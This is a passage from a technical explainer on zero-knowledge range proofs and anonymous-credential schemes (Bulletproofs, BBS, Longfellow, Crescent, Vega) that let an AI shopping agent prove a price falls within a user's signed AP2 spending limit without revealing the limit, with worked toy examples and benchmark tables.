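The halving accounts for most of the saving, and the unmasked lists a and w show how it works. The agent splits each list in half and calculates two cross terms. The first half of a with the second half of w gives 64, and the second half of a with the first half of w gives 2 + 4 = 6. The agent commits to both terms and then receives a challenge, say 2.

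The agent now doubles the first half of a, halves the second half, and adds the results, which gives (0, ½, 2½, 0). For w, it halves the first half and doubles the second before adding, which gives (32½, 65, 130, 260). The inner product of these shorter lists is 32½ + 325 = 357½. The seller expects the original 100, plus 64 times the square of the challenge, plus 6 divided by that square, which is 100 + 256 + 1½ = 357½.

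An agent that had lied about the 100 would have needed to know the challenge before committing to the cross terms. (The real protocol has no fractions. Arithmetic modulo q has a whole number that plays the part of ½.)

The lists now have four entries instead of eight. Two more rounds reduce them to one entry each, and the agent sends those two numbers. Each round costs two curve points, so the total is

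2·log₂(n) + 4 curve points and 5 numbers

The four extra points are one commitment to the lists, one to the masks, and one to each of the two numbers that describe the masks' effect. The five numbers are the two final entries, the masked inner product, and the two random values the seller needs to check the commitments.

Each point or number takes 32 bytes on the curve that Gopalakrishna uses. For n = 32, the proof has 14 points and 5 numbers, which take 19 × 32 = 608 bytes. For n = 64, it has 16 points and 5 numbers, which take 672 bytes. The commitment C adds 32 bytes.

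Doubling the number of bits therefore adds only 64 bytes, which helps with stablecoins. USDC is counted in millionths of a dollar, so 32 bits cover amounts only up to $4,294.97, while 64 bits cover up to about $18 trillion.

If the agent computes its challenges with a hash, the hash's input must include the statement being proved, here D and n. Bünz and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover could otherwise prove false statements.

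An agent that has to prove two differences, such as one for a limit and one for a budget, can combine them in one proof. Gopalakrishna measured a joint proof for two 64-bit numbers at 736 bytes, compared with 1,344 bytes for separate proofs. Verifying the joint proof took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 for the separate proofs.

### Smaller proofs

Later versions of Bulletproofs keep the same commitments. Bulletproofs+ cuts a 64-bit range proof from 672 to 576 bytes by sending three fewer items, and takes about the same amount of computation.

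Bulletproofs++ replaces the bits with digits in a larger base. In base 16, for example, 100 is written as 64, because 6 × 16 + 4 = 100, and a 32-bit number has eight digits instead of 32. The agent proves that every digit appears in a public table of permitted digits. *SoK*, a survey of range proofs (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), reports that this shortens the proof and speeds up proving and verifying. Proof size grows with log n / log log n instead of log n, a modest saving at 32 or 64 bits.

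*SilentLedger* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Bulletproofs++ for the 32-bit amounts in a private payment system. On a desktop Intel i7-10500, a whole transaction, including the range proof for its two amounts, takes 11.63 milliseconds to generate and 22.43 to verify. Another recent design, *VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025), aims specifically at efficient verification.

A different family of range proofs uses squares instead of digits. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, such as 100 = 7² + 5² + 5² + 1², and no negative number is. But in arithmetic modulo a prime, negative numbers can also be sums of squares. In the toy version, the forbidden difference of −2 is equivalent to 9, which is 3². The prover must therefore also show that the numbers being squared are small enough for the equation to hold in ordinary whole numbers.

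One version of Sharp, a recent scheme of this type, needs only 335 bytes to prove a 32-bit range. Its shortest versions have a weaker guarantee, because a cheating prover may be able to use a fraction as the committed value. Christ and colleagues consider this weaker guarantee sufficient for credentials. It should also be enough for a spending limit if the signer has already fixed L as a whole number of cents.

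SNARKs are short proofs that can cover almost any calculation. With Groth16, a common SNARK, a range proof takes 192 bytes whether the number has 32 bits or 64. But Groth16 needs a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then has to destroy the secrets. Anyone who kept them could prove false statements. If an agent's provider ran the setup alone, sellers would have to trust the provider not to approve purchases above the limit. Several organisations can share the setup so that none of them holds the complete secret. Bulletproofs avoid the problem because a public hash generates all their parameters.

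### Speed

Gopalakrishna's measurements from 2026 come from one virtual processor core on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon. They show how Bulletproofs scale with n:

| n | Largest difference in dollars | Proof size | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2.55 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
| 16 | $655.35 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms |
| 32 | $42.9 million | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms |
| 64 | $184 quadrillion | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |

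At 32 bits, one core can verify nearly a thousand Bulletproofs a second. The bit-by-bit version took 749 milliseconds to create a proof and 766 to verify it on the same machine. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of Bulletproofs because the bit-by-bit code is in Python and the Bulletproofs code is in Rust, which is much faster at this kind of arithmetic.

Christ and colleagues compare several types of proof at 32 bits. They ran all but one of these on a server with an AMD EPYC 7443P processor. The figures for Sharp come from its own developers, who used a MacBook Pro with a 2.3 GHz Intel i7:

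| Proof | Size | Proving | Verifying | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | about 610 bytes | 6.32 ms | 1.37 ms | No |
| Sharp | 335 bytes | 0.97 ms | 0.74 ms | No |
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | 31.18 ms | 4 ms | Yes |
| HashWires, base 16 | 231 bytes | 0.003 ms | 0.002 ms | No |

HashWires, the digit-by-digit hash-chain method, is hundreds of times faster than the other methods here, but it needs an honest signer to build the chains. The speed hardly matters for a single purchase, because even Groth16 adds only about 35 milliseconds to a checkout.

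Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* states that a Bulletproof takes longer to verify than a SNARK, but the table shows the reverse, probably because the task is so small. Verification time grows with the size of the statement for Bulletproofs but stays nearly constant for a SNARK such as Groth16. A 32-bit comparison is small enough that the Bulletproof's total verification time is less than the SNARK's fixed verification time.

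*zk-DEAP* (2026), a study of a protocol for adding up encrypted data, also found that Bulletproofs were faster to verify than SNARKs. With 8-bit numbers, Bulletproofs took between 1.1 and 1.2 milliseconds and SNARKs took 9.70. The data package with the SNARK was also larger, at 1,981 bytes against 924, so a short proof does not guarantee a short message. The package with a zk-STARK, a general-purpose proof without a trusted setup, took 18,803 bytes. The study cautions that its versions differ in more than the type of proof.

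SNARKs make more sense when the agent also has to prove something complicated. Christ and colleagues point out that a system that already uses a SNARK for another purpose can easily include the range check in it. For example, a proof that an ordinary signature on the mandate is valid could also show that the price is within the limit.

### A fixed n

An agent could save a little space by choosing the smallest n that fits the difference. For the sneakers, the difference of 100 cents fits into 8 bits, so the proof would shrink from 608 to 480 bytes. But the seller has to know n to verify the proof, so it would learn that L − p is at most 255 cents and that the limit is therefore between $199.00 and $201.55.

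A larger n would also reveal information about the limit. Suppose that agents choose among 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, and that another customer has a limit of $1,000 for the same shoes. The difference between the limit and the price is 80,100 cents, which is too large for 16 bits, so that customer's agent uses 32. The seller can infer from the proof's length that the difference was at least $655.36 and that this customer would have paid at least $854.36, even though the proof itself is perfectly zero-knowledge.

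Every agent should therefore use the same n for a given currency unit, and verifiers should reject any other value. With n = 32, every proof in cents reveals only that L is at least p and exceeds it by less than about $42.9 million, an upper bound that is useless to a shoe seller. Fixing n adds 128 bytes to the sneaker buyer's proof and about four milliseconds to the proving time.

### Who chose the limit

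A range proof cannot show where the limit L came from, so a hijacked agent could commit to an invented limit of $1 million and still pass every check. Christ and colleagues write that any such protocol must assume that the prover and verifier agree on the commitment.

The obvious solution is for the signer to sign C. The trusted surface would have to calculate C itself, as with hash chains. The seller would check the signature on C, then the range proof.

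However, sellers could then recognise the mandate by its commitment, as they can with a hash chain. The agent can disguise C by adding a random multiple of H. The new point, C′ = C + s·H, still commits to L but looks unrelated to C. But an ordinary signature on C is not valid for C′, so the commitment can't be both fresh and signed. BBS signatures solve this by letting the agent prove that the signer signed L without showing the signature or reusing a commitment.

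## BBS signatures on the limit

A BBS signature covers a list of numbers, and its holder can prove that the signature exists without showing it. Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham described the original scheme in 2004. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos et al., 2026) sets out the current version, which is still a draft. The scheme lets the agent disclose or hide each signed field, but it cannot compare a hidden limit with a price. That comparison needs an additional proof, which is fairly easy to attach because BBS can sign a number without hashing it first.

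### One signature over four fields

Suppose that the mandate for the sneakers has four fields:

| Symbol | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Limit | 20000 |
| m₂ | Currency | USD |
| m₃ | Expiry | One hour after signing |
| m₄ | Agent's secret key | A random number |

The signer hashes text such as "USD" to turn it into a number, then combines the four fields into one curve point:

B = P₁ + d·Q₁ + m₁·H₁ + m₂·H₂ + m₃·H₃ + m₄·H₄

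P₁, Q₁ and the four H points are fixed and public. The number d is a hash of information that every verifier sees, including the signer's public key. The signer then calculates

A = (1/(x + e))·B

where x is the signer's private key and e is a hash of x, the fields and d. The signature is the pair (A, e). It takes 80 bytes however many fields the mandate has.

This example uses the toy arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, but with powers in place of multiples. The mandate's only field is a limit of 5, P₁ = 4, H₁ = 2, and the example omits d. Then B = 4 × 2^5, which leaves 13. If x = 3 and e = 4, then x + e = 7, and the signer needs the number that undoes a multiplication by 7 in the exponent. Exponents repeat every 11 steps and 7 × 8 = 56 leaves 1 after division by 11, so that number is 8. The signer calculates A = 13^8, which leaves 2. As a check, A^7 = 2^7 leaves 13, the same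 as B. If the agent changes the limit to 6, B becomes 3 and the check fails.

A verifier does not know x, so it cannot do this check directly. It uses a *pairing*, a function h of two points that allows a multiplier to move from one point to the other:

h(x·P, V) = h(P, x·V)

The signer's public key is W = x·V, where V is another fixed point. A verifier with the signature and all the fields checks that h(A, W + e·V) equals h(B, V), which is true only if (x + e)·A = B. Most curves have no practical pairing, so BBS uses BLS12-381, a curve that has one.

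### Proving possession of the signature

The agent should not send (A, e) to the seller, because every seller would see the same pair. A seller that knew the other fields could also find the limit by trying different amounts in B until the signature verified.

For each presentation, the agent instead picks two new random numbers, u and v, and calculates

A′ = uv·A

B′ = v·B

E = u·B′ − e·A′

For a valid signature, u·B′ equals (x + e)·A′, so E equals x·A′. The seller can confirm this with the signer's public key by checking that h(A′, W) = h(E, V).

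In the toy version, an agent with u = 2 and v = 3 sends one seller A′ = 18, B′ = 12 and E = 13. With u = 4 and v = 2, it sends another seller A′ = 3, B′ = 8 and E = 4. Both presentations pass, because 18^3 = 13 and 3^3 = 4 modulo 23, but the two sellers receive no value in common.

The agent also has to show that B′ contains the fields it discloses. If these are the currency and the expiry, the seller can calculate part of B without help:

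P₁ + d·Q₁ + m₂·H₂ + m₃·H₃

The agent proves that adding its hidden fields to this sum gives (1/v)·B′, which is B. It also proves that it knows the u and e used to compute E. Both proofs use Schnorr's protocol with several secrets at once, and the agent sends one reply per secret.

The agent computes the challenge by hashing an input that includes a *presentation header*, which is text the agent chooses. If the agent includes the seller's name, a random number from the seller and the hash of the $199 checkout in this header, nobody can use the proof for another seller or another order.

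Anyone who has the signature and all four fields can make such a proof. If the signer knew m₄, a thief who broke into the signer's records could spend under the mandate. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) extends the scheme to prevent this. The agent sends the signer a commitment to its secret key and proves that it knows the key. The signer adds the commitment to B and signs the result without learning the key.

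The signer must supply the limit itself, as with a hash chain, because it cannot trust a hijacked agent to do so.

### Linking the signed limit to a commitment

B contains the limit as the term 20000·H₁. The agent can make a new Pedersen commitment, C = 20000·G + r·H, and prove that B and C contain the same number. Kalos and Bernstein call this *committed disclosure*.

In Schnorr's protocol, the prover picks a random mask w and answers a challenge k with w + k × secret. For committed disclosure, the agent uses the same mask for the limit in two proofs, one about the signature and one about C. Both proofs use the same challenge, and the seller puts the same reply for the limit into both equations.

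Suppose an agent in the toy version has a signed limit of 5 but commits to 9. If its mask for the signature is 3 and the challenge is 4, the reply is 3 + 4 × 5 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11. A mask of 9 for the false commitment would give a matching reply, because 9 + 4 × 9 = 45 is also 1 modulo 11. But the agent has to choose both masks before it knows the challenge. If the challenge is 5, the replies are 6 and 10 modulo 11, so the seller rejects the proof. The agent succeeds one time in 11 here and practically never on a real curve.

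The BBS signature covers the limit, not C, so the agent can pick a new r and make a new C for every shop.

However, the signer has to sign the limit itself rather than a hash of it. Standard BBS software hashes every field before signing it, including numbers. The hash of "20000" is a number of about 76 digits that is unrelated to the size of the limit, so an honest agent's range proof would fail. Looker and colleagues allow applications to sign numbers directly, provided everyone knows which fields are numbers.

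The seller must also check which field C refers to. If the mandate stores its expiry as seconds since 1970, an agent could link C to the expiry and prove a "limit" of about 1.8 billion cents, or $18 million. The proof includes the field's position, so a careful seller would notice.

### The state of the software

Kalos and Bernstein added committed disclosure to their draft in June 2026. They took the idea from *Vision*, in which Lehmann, Sidorenko and Zacharakis (2025) present a design for building credentials from interchangeable parts. Lehmann and colleagues criticise current standards work for duplicating effort by developing each variant separately.

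Range proofs are outside the draft's scope. Its software returns C and r to the agent, which can pass them to a separate range-proof program. The agent must never send r to the seller, who could subtract r·H from C and then find the limit by trying every amount.

The draft is not ready for use in payments. It still hashes every field, and its test values are under revision. One step is also wrong. It should count the hidden fields but gives their length in bytes, so a verifier would count 96 fields instead of three. A payment company could write its own version, but Looker and colleagues advise against private variants and ask for a peer-reviewed security analysis of any new variant.

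### The proof for the sneakers

With these parts in place, the purchase would work as follows:

1. The user approves a limit of $200. The signer signs the limit, the currency, the expiry and the agent's blinded key.
2. The seller quotes p = 19900 and sends a random number.
3. The agent disguises the signature as A′, B′ and E, and discloses the currency and expiry.
4. The agent commits to the limit as C = 20000·G + r·H and proves that C contains the signed limit.
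5. Both sides calculate C − 19900·G, which hides the difference of 100. The agent adds a 32-bit Bulletproof that the difference is not negative.
6. The seller checks all the proofs, confirms that the currency is USD and makes sure that the mandate has not expired.

| What the seller receives | Size | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| BBS proof | 368 bytes | A trusted signer signed a mandate with this currency and expiry, and the sender knows its secret key |
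| C and its link to the signature | 80 bytes | C contains the signed limit |
| Range proof | 832 bytes | The limit is at least $199.00 |
| Total | 1,280 bytes | |

The seller receives the currency and expiry as well, and a few dozen bytes that describe the layout.

A BBS proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field. The proof here hides the limit, the agent's key and the random number that blinded the key during signing. Hiding twelve shops in the mandate would add 384 bytes to the proof, whereas an SD-JWT would need about 730 bytes for their digests.

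The same Bulletproof took 608 bytes on the curve Gopalakrishna used. On BLS12-381, each of its 14 points takes 48 bytes instead of 32, which brings the total to 832. The agent could keep the range proof on the smaller curve, but it would then have to prove that commitments on the two curves contain the same limit.

Looker and colleagues give no timings, but counting operations gives a rough estimate. The agent multiplies a curve point about 20 times to create the BBS proof and the link to C. The seller does about 14 multiplications and two pairings. On one desktop core, current software typically takes 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds for a multiplication and about 1 millisecond for a pairing, so each side needs 2 to 7 milliseconds.

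The range proof takes longer to create, and on BLS12-381 it is perhaps two to five times slower than in Gopalakrishna's measurements. The agent would therefore need roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds in total and the seller 5 to 12, which would not be noticeable at a checkout.

### What can still identify the user

Two BBS proofs from the same mandate are unlinkable even if the sellers and the signer combine their records. This guarantee covers only the proof, and other information in the purchase can still identify the user.

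The signer's public key can make a user's purchases linkable, because every seller needs it to check the proof. If each user signs mandates with a personal key, that key identifies the user in every shop, and BBS provides no unlinkability. Users can hide only among others whose mandates come from the same signer. This could be a large agent provider, which would also see their limits.

An exact expiry time is almost as revealing. Few other users will have a mandate that expires at 14:32:07 on the same day, so two sellers who see this time can link the user's purchases. The signer can round the time up to the next full hour. The agent could also hide the expiry and prove that it is still in the future. Combining this comparison with the one for the limit would add 208 bytes to the proof.

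Sellers can also recognise the agent's public key if the agent discloses the same one to each seller. The hidden key in Kalos and Bernstein's scheme avoids this, but AP2's format would have to change to support it.

Sellers also see how many fields a mandate has and the position of each field the agent discloses. Looker and colleagues recommend that signers pad all mandates to the same length and keep the fields in a fixed order.

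Even if every mandate looks the same, a reusable payment token or a delivery address identifies the customer, and a network address may too.

Unlinkability also makes misuse harder to detect. A hijacked agent could use one $200 mandate in ten shops, and each seller would see a valid proof that looked new. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes a way for a verifier to recognise repeated presentations made to it. One shop could then notice a second purchase, but the ten shops still could not tell that they had all accepted the same mandate.

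### Comparisons in AnonCreds

Older credentials support the comparison that BBS lacks. *BLS-MT-ZKP* (Bećirović Ramić, Prazina and colleagues, 2024) traces anonymous credentials from David Chaum's theoretical proposal in 1985 to the first practical scheme, by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, and then to IBM's Idemix. AnonCreds, a later credential format, uses Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signatures and has built-in predicates, so a seller can ask for proof that the "limit" field is at least 19900, and the wallet creates the proof.

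These signatures use arithmetic modulo the product of two large secret primes. The wallet proves that L − p is not negative by writing it as a sum of four squares. In the toy arithmetic, a negative difference can pass this test because everyone knows how often exponents repeat. In AnonCreds, only the signer knows this, so the agent cannot cheat this way.

AnonCreds proofs are much larger than BBS proofs. A Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signature in AnonCreds takes roughly 670 bytes, compared with 80 for a BBS signature, and a proof with one comparison takes several kilobytes. AnonCreds also restricts comparisons to signed 32-bit numbers. The largest amount it can compare is therefore about $21 million if amounts are counted in cents, but only $2,147 if they are counted in millionths of a dollar, as in USDC.

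### Keys in secure chips

Phones can keep a private key in a secure chip, which signs data without releasing the key, so malware cannot copy it. These chips support ECDSA, a common signature scheme, but not BBS. A user's phone would have to create a BBS mandate in software outside the chip, where malware could steal the signing key. Malware could steal an agent's secret key m₄ for the same reason.

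This is one reason Europe's digital identity wallets do not yet use such credentials. According to slides from HPI, a German computer science institute, the rules for national identity credentials permit only approved cryptographic methods. These do not include zero-knowledge proofs, which secure hardware also does not support.

Signers that run their own servers face a similar obstacle, because certified hardware for storing their keys does not support BBS. Ringers (2026), in *Augmenting BBS with Conventional Signatures*, proposes that the signer also sign part of the BBS signature with an ECDSA key kept in such hardware. A thief who stole only the BBS key could not forge a complete mandate. But the agent has to show the ECDSA signature, so sellers can link its presentations. Ringers considers this acceptable when the disclosed fields already identify the user, and they do for a home delivery.

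BBS#, a variant from the French telecoms company Orange, works with the ECDSA keys in existing phones and does not need a pairing curve. *Making BBS Anonymous Credentials eIDAS 2.0 Compliant* (Dumanois and Traoré, 2024) presents it as a way to meet Europe's security rules. A transaction takes about 70 milliseconds with Android's StrongBox chip.

In W3C's *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14* (2025), a speaker describes BBS# as a two-party model in which the signer and the verifier are the same. This is a drawback for shopping, because a shoe seller is not the signer and would need the signer's help to check the proof. If the signer has to take part in the purchase, it could simply compare the price with the limit itself.

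Celi, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding*, keep BBS and add a proof about the chip. The chip signs the seller's random number with ECDSA, and the agent proves that it has this signature without revealing the chip's public key, Q. It shows one part of the signature, a random point K, and proves that

z·K = α·S + Q

Here S is a fixed public point, and both sides can calculate α from K and the seller's random number. The agent hides Q and the number z, which comes from the rest of the signature. According to IETF slides on the method, recent improvements reduce the time and size of its main components by 25 to 30%. Kalos and Bernstein expect a proof of this kind to use committed disclosure, as a range proof would.

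An agent often runs in a data centre, where a cloud company may operate the secure hardware. *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware* (Friedrichs, Harding et al., 2025) presents credentials designed for this situation. The agent contacts the hardware once per presentation, and the credentials protect the user's privacy even if the hardware is dishonest. However, the version for remote hardware uses BLS signatures, which need a pairing curve that certified hardware does not yet support.

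All of these designs require signers to adopt BBS or a variant of it. If signers keep using only ECDSA, the agent has to prove in zero knowledge that the ECDSA signature is valid and that the signed limit is at least the price.

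## Zero-knowledge proofs about ordinary signatures

With a proof about an ordinary ECDSA signature, the signer can keep its existing software, and only the agent and the seller need new software. Paquin (2024), who co-developed a system of this kind called Crescent, argues that BBS would require an overhaul of existing systems just as the industry is preparing for quantum-resistant cryptography. But the agent has to prove much more than with BBS, because the signer signs a hash of the encoded text that contains the limit.

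### The checks for an AP2 mandate

Most systems of this kind express a statement as a *circuit*, a fixed list of additions and multiplications whose result is 0 only if the statement is true. For the sneaker purchase, the circuit's public inputs are the price of 19900, the currency, the current time, the signer's public key and the hash of a message the agent has signed for this seller. Its secret inputs are the open mandate, both signatures and the agent's public key.

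For AP2's sample mandate, the agent has to prove seven things:

1. *Signature.* The signed part of the mandate is 231 characters long. Its SHA-256 hash has a valid ECDSA signature on P-256, a widely used curve, from a key that the seller trusts.
2. *Digest.* The signed part contains the digest of the large disclosure, which is 743 characters long. The agent has to hash the disclosure and get the same digest.
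3. *Decoding.* The disclosure is in base64url, where four characters stand for three bytes. Decoding produces 557 bytes of JSON, a text format for names and values.
4. *Position.* The "max" value belongs to the condition of type "payment.amount_range". In the sample, the limit starts at the 137th character of the decoded text, and the agent has to convert its five digits into the number 20000.
5. *Comparison.* The price of 19900 is at most 20000, and the currency is USD.
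6. *Expiry.* The expiry time in the mandate is later than the current time.
7. *Possession.* The public key in the mandate verifies the agent's signature on a message with the seller's random number and the hash of the checkout.

For the last check, the agent should use a separate message rather than reuse its closed payment mandate. That mandate contains a hash of the open mandate, and because the hash would be the same in every shop, sellers could use it to link their records. Showing the agent's public key would save some work, but would also make its purchases linkable.

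### Finding the right number

The position check is easy to get wrong because a mandate with a budget has a second field called "max", inside the budget condition. If the circuit accepted any field with that name, an agent with a limit of $200 and a budget of $1,000 might be able to buy a $900 pair of shoes.

A field's position can also vary with the text before it, so the agent supplies the position as a secret input and the circuit has to confirm it. Google's *Reviews* describes a missing check of this kind in Longfellow, the company's proof system for existing credentials. David Cook of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group found that the circuit didn't confirm that a field's position was inside the signed document, so a prover could put invented values after the end of the document and point the circuit to them. An agent could have added a "max" of 9999999 the same way. Google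 fixed the flaw in version 0.8.4.

The maximum of 100.50 in one of AP2's examples would cause another problem. A circuit that reads digits until it meets another character would take this as 100 cents, or $1.00. A circuit that skips the decimal point would correctly get 10050, but would get 1005 if the same amount were written as 100.5. JSON also allows 20000 to be written as 20000.0 or 2e4. The simplest solution is for every signer to write the limit in cents, using digits only, and for the circuit to reject anything else.

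### Why ordinary signatures and hashes are expensive

Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes a few dozen multiplications in a circuit. Hashing 64 bytes with SHA-256 typically takes more than 20,000.

SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which ordinary processors do very quickly. Many proof systems instead calculate with remainders modulo a large prime, so they have to represent each bit as a separate number. One common operation, XOR, gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. For bits a and b, a circuit has to calculate this as a + b − 2ab, which includes a multiplication. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks. AP2's sample needs four blocks for the signed part and 12 for the disclosure, including padding.

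ECDSA is difficult for a different reason. Its verification equation can be written as

e·G + r·Q = s·K

where e is the hash of the signed text, G is a fixed point, Q is the public key, r and s are the two numbers in the signature, and K is a point whose first coordinate gives r. Calculating both sides takes thousands of multiplications modulo the prime that defines P-256.

A proof system that uses another prime gets different results. For example, 5 × 7 has remainder 12 when divided by 23 but remainder 1 when divided by 17. The usual remedy is to split each 256-bit number into small pieces, multiply the pieces and prove that every piece is in range, which turns each multiplication into many. Groth16 has this problem because it requires a pairing curve, and P-256 has no practical pairing.

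### Longfellow

Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat published Longfellow's design in November 2024 in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*. The system uses different arithmetic for each difficult task. It handles signatures modulo P-256's own prime, so it doesn't need to split the numbers, and SHA-256 in a binary arithmetic where XOR is addition. A short authentication code shows that both parts of the proof use the same values, such as the hash e.

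Frigo and shelat (2026), in *Longfellow ZK*, set out the proof in three stages:

1. The agent commits to its secret inputs and to a set of random masks.
2. The agent proves that it calculated the circuit correctly, using a method called *sumcheck*. It masks its messages because they would otherwise reveal information about the mandate.
3. The agent uses another method, *Ligero*, to prove that the messages under the masks would pass all of the seller's checks.

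The circuit has layers, and each result in a layer is a sum of products of results from the layer before. The seller gives each result in a layer a random weight and checks the weighted total instead of every result separately. The total has a huge number of terms, but sumcheck lets the seller verify it without adding them up.

A small example is the formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four terms are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the sum is 11. In the toy arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, the proof goes as follows:

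1. The agent adds up the terms for y only, which leaves the line 7x + 2. The seller checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11. They are 2 and 9.
2. The seller picks a random x = 5. The line's value there is 37, which leaves 14.
3. The agent sends f(5, y), which is 15y + 11. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 26, and their sum also leaves 14.
4. The seller picks a random y = 4, where the second line gives 71, which leaves 2. It then calculates f(5, 4) directly and gets the same result.

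An agent that claimed a sum of 12 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at at most one point, so the claim would almost certainly still be false after a random challenge, and the seller would catch it in the last check. With n variables, the seller needs only n rounds to verify a sum of 2^n terms. In Longfellow, the last check depends on values from the previous layer, so the agent repeats the procedure layer by layer until only the circuit's inputs remain.

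Ligero supplies the commitment to those inputs. The agent arranges its secret numbers in rows and appends random numbers to each row. It treats each row as points on a polynomial and extends the row by evaluating the polynomial at many more positions. For example, if a row has one random number, 6, and one secret, 5, the polynomial is the straight line that passes through 6 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, and its value at position 4 is 2. The agent hashes each column of the extended table and combines the hashes into a single value, which is the commitment.

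Later, the seller asks for a random combination of the rows and a few random columns, and checks that they match. If the agent changed the secret from 5 to 9, it would get a different line, and almost every column would change. But a seller who sees only the 2 at position 4 can't work out the secret, because any possible secret could produce that 2 with some random number. Similar tests let the agent prove sums and products of the committed numbers, which is enough to show that its sumcheck messages were correct.

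Longfellow has no trusted setup, and its security assumes only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. However, its proofs are large, at about 300 kB according to eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, an entry on a website about privacy in digital identity. The same website's comparison of Longfellow and Crescent (eid-privacy, 2025) reports that a Pixel 6 phone took 1.17 seconds to create a proof about a mobile identity document and 0.68 seconds to verify one.

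The software has become faster since then. Google's *Benchmarks* gives these proving times from October 2025 for a Mac with an M4 chip, using a single thread to save users' batteries:

| Task | Proving time |
|---|---|
| One ECDSA signature | 16.7 ms |
| Two ECDSA signatures | 26.5 ms |
| 4 blocks of SHA-256 | 18.7 ms |
| 16 blocks of SHA-256 | 65.6 ms |
| 32 blocks of SHA-256 | 125.2 ms |

Proving the two signatures and 16 blocks in the mandate for the sneakers would take about 92 milliseconds, roughly 70% of it for hashing. This estimate leaves out the decoding and the search for the limit, and a phone would be slower.

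The circuit's size can reveal something about the mandate, just as the length of a range proof can reveal something about the limit. If agents chose the smallest circuit that fitted, a seller could tell whether a mandate listed many shops or few. Using 32 blocks for every mandate would prevent this but nearly double the hashing time.

Longfellow is already in use for age checks. Google announced that Google Wallet would use zero-knowledge proofs to verify ages, with the dating app Bumble as a partner, and IETF slides list the system as deployed there. Proving a purchase is within a spending limit would require a new circuit for AP2's mandates, and the flaw Cook found shows why that circuit would need independent review.

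### Crescent

Microsoft's Crescent does most of its computation in a preparation stage. It works with mobile driving licences and JSON Web Tokens without requiring issuers to change their systems, according to *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems*.

The holder first makes a Groth16 proof that the credential has a valid signature and contains certain values. This takes a long time, but the holder does it only once per credential. For each presentation, the holder then disguises the same proof with new random numbers. A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, and the verifier's check includes a pairing of two of them, A and B. The multipliers u and 1/u cancel out, so

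h(u·A, (1/u)·B) = h(A, B)

for any random u. The points look different each time, but their pairing stays the same. A second random number disguises the third point and completes the change.

The seller's check also uses the values from the credential, including the limit. To hide them, the agent replaces them with a commitment and uses Schnorr-style proofs to show that it knows the committed values. It can then link the limit to a Pedersen commitment and attach a range proof, as with BBS.

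According to eid-privacy's comparison, preparing an SD-JWT takes 20 seconds and 593 MB on a workstation with an Intel Xeon W-2133, while preparing a mobile driving licence takes 140 seconds and 1.1 GB. A mandate would also need a proof that the holder has the credential's private key, which these figures exclude. After preparation, each presentation takes about one second on a phone and verification takes a few milliseconds, according to eid-privacy's *Crescent*.

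A driving licence lasts for years, so its owner would hardly notice a 20-second preparation, but mandates can be much shorter-lived. In AP2's sample, the agent signs the closed mandate only 13 seconds after the time on the open one, before the preparation would have finished.

Crescent also needs a trusted setup for every circuit, so a change to AP2's mandate format could require a new setup. Crescent's sample application does not include payments. Biometric Update describes two demonstrations, in which one user proves to an online clinic that they work at a company and another proves to a social network that they are over 18.

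### Vega and OpenAC

Vega, a newer system from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, needs no trusted setup and is fast without a long preparation. Hashing repeats the same calculation for each block, so to save time, Vega *folds* these repeated calculations into one before proving it. It can also save time by reusing work on the parts of a credential that don't change between presentations. *Vega* reports proving times below 100 milliseconds on a "commodity client device".

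Its developers more than halved the proving time in about six months. In November 2025, Kaviani and Setty (2025) reported that proving a statement about a 1,920-byte credential took 212 milliseconds and verifying it took 51, with a 150 kB proof. By May 2026, they had reduced proving to 92 milliseconds, verifying to 23 and the proof to 108 kB. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026), which reports these results, also gives figures for an 896-byte credential of 62 milliseconds to prove and 17 to verify, with an 83 kB proof. The sneaker mandate has 974 characters to hash, so it is closer in size to the smaller credential, although its nested encoding would add some work.

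| System | Trusted setup | Preparation | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow, Pixel 6 | No | None | 1.17 s | 0.68 s | about 300 kB |
| Crescent, SD-JWT | Yes | 20 s on a workstation | about 1 s on a phone | a few ms | small |
| Vega, 1,920 bytes, client device | No | Optional reuse | 92 ms | 23 ms | 108 kB |
| BBS with a Bulletproof, estimate for a desktop core | No | None | 15–40 ms | 5–12 ms | 1.3 kB |

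These measurements come from different machines and documents, so they are only roughly comparable. BBS has by far the smallest proof among the systems without a trusted setup. But Vega's 108 kB proof is no larger than many product photos, and a web shop could easily receive it at checkout. For an ordinary online purchase, proof size is a much smaller obstacle to Vega than replacing every signer's software and hardware is to BBS.

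OpenAC, an open design for proofs about existing credentials, comes closer to AP2's format. Eagen, Ngo and colleagues (*OpenAC*, 2026) designed it to fit the requirements for Europe's digital identity wallets. The software on OpenAC's website works with SD-JWTs signed on P-256 and can compare a credential's fields with numbers. It uses Spartan2, a proof system that needs no trusted setup.

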